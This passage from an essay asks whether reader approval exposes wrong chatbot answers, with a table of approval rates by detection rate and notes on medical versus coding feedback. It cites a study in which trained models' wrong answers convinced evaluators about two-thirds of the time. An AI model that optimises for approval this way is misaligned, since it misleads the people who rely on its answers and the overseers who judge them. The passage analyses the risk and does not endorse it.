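A more modest worry, which doesn't depend on superhuman persuasion, is that readers may not notice when an answer is wrong. Someone who tries a bad omelet recipe soon finds out, but a person given a wrong answer about a drug interaction may never know. Suppose readers approve of 80 percent of correct answers, 80 percent of wrong answers when they miss the mistake, and 10 percent of wrong answers when they notice it.

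| Readers who notice the mistake | Approval of the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 60% | 38% |
| 20% | 66% |
| 2% | 79% |

In the first row, the developer gets a clear warning. In the last row, the wrong answer scores little more than a point below the correct one, so slightly better writing could put it ahead. Low detection rates seem realistic, because Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted about two-thirds of the trained models' wrong answers on the reading task.

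Chatbots can also remove a check that search provided by accident. Ten results from different publishers may contradict each other, which lets the reader see that a claim is disputed. A reader who gets a single answer won't see the dispute unless the answer includes it or they open the sources.

The optimistic reading therefore applies better to some subjects than to others. Programmers find out when code fails, and a tax office may reject a return that followed bad advice. Model developers could collect these outcomes and train on them. But if a patient gets worse after following a wrong answer about a rare disease, the decline could have many causes, and the developer will probably never hear about it.
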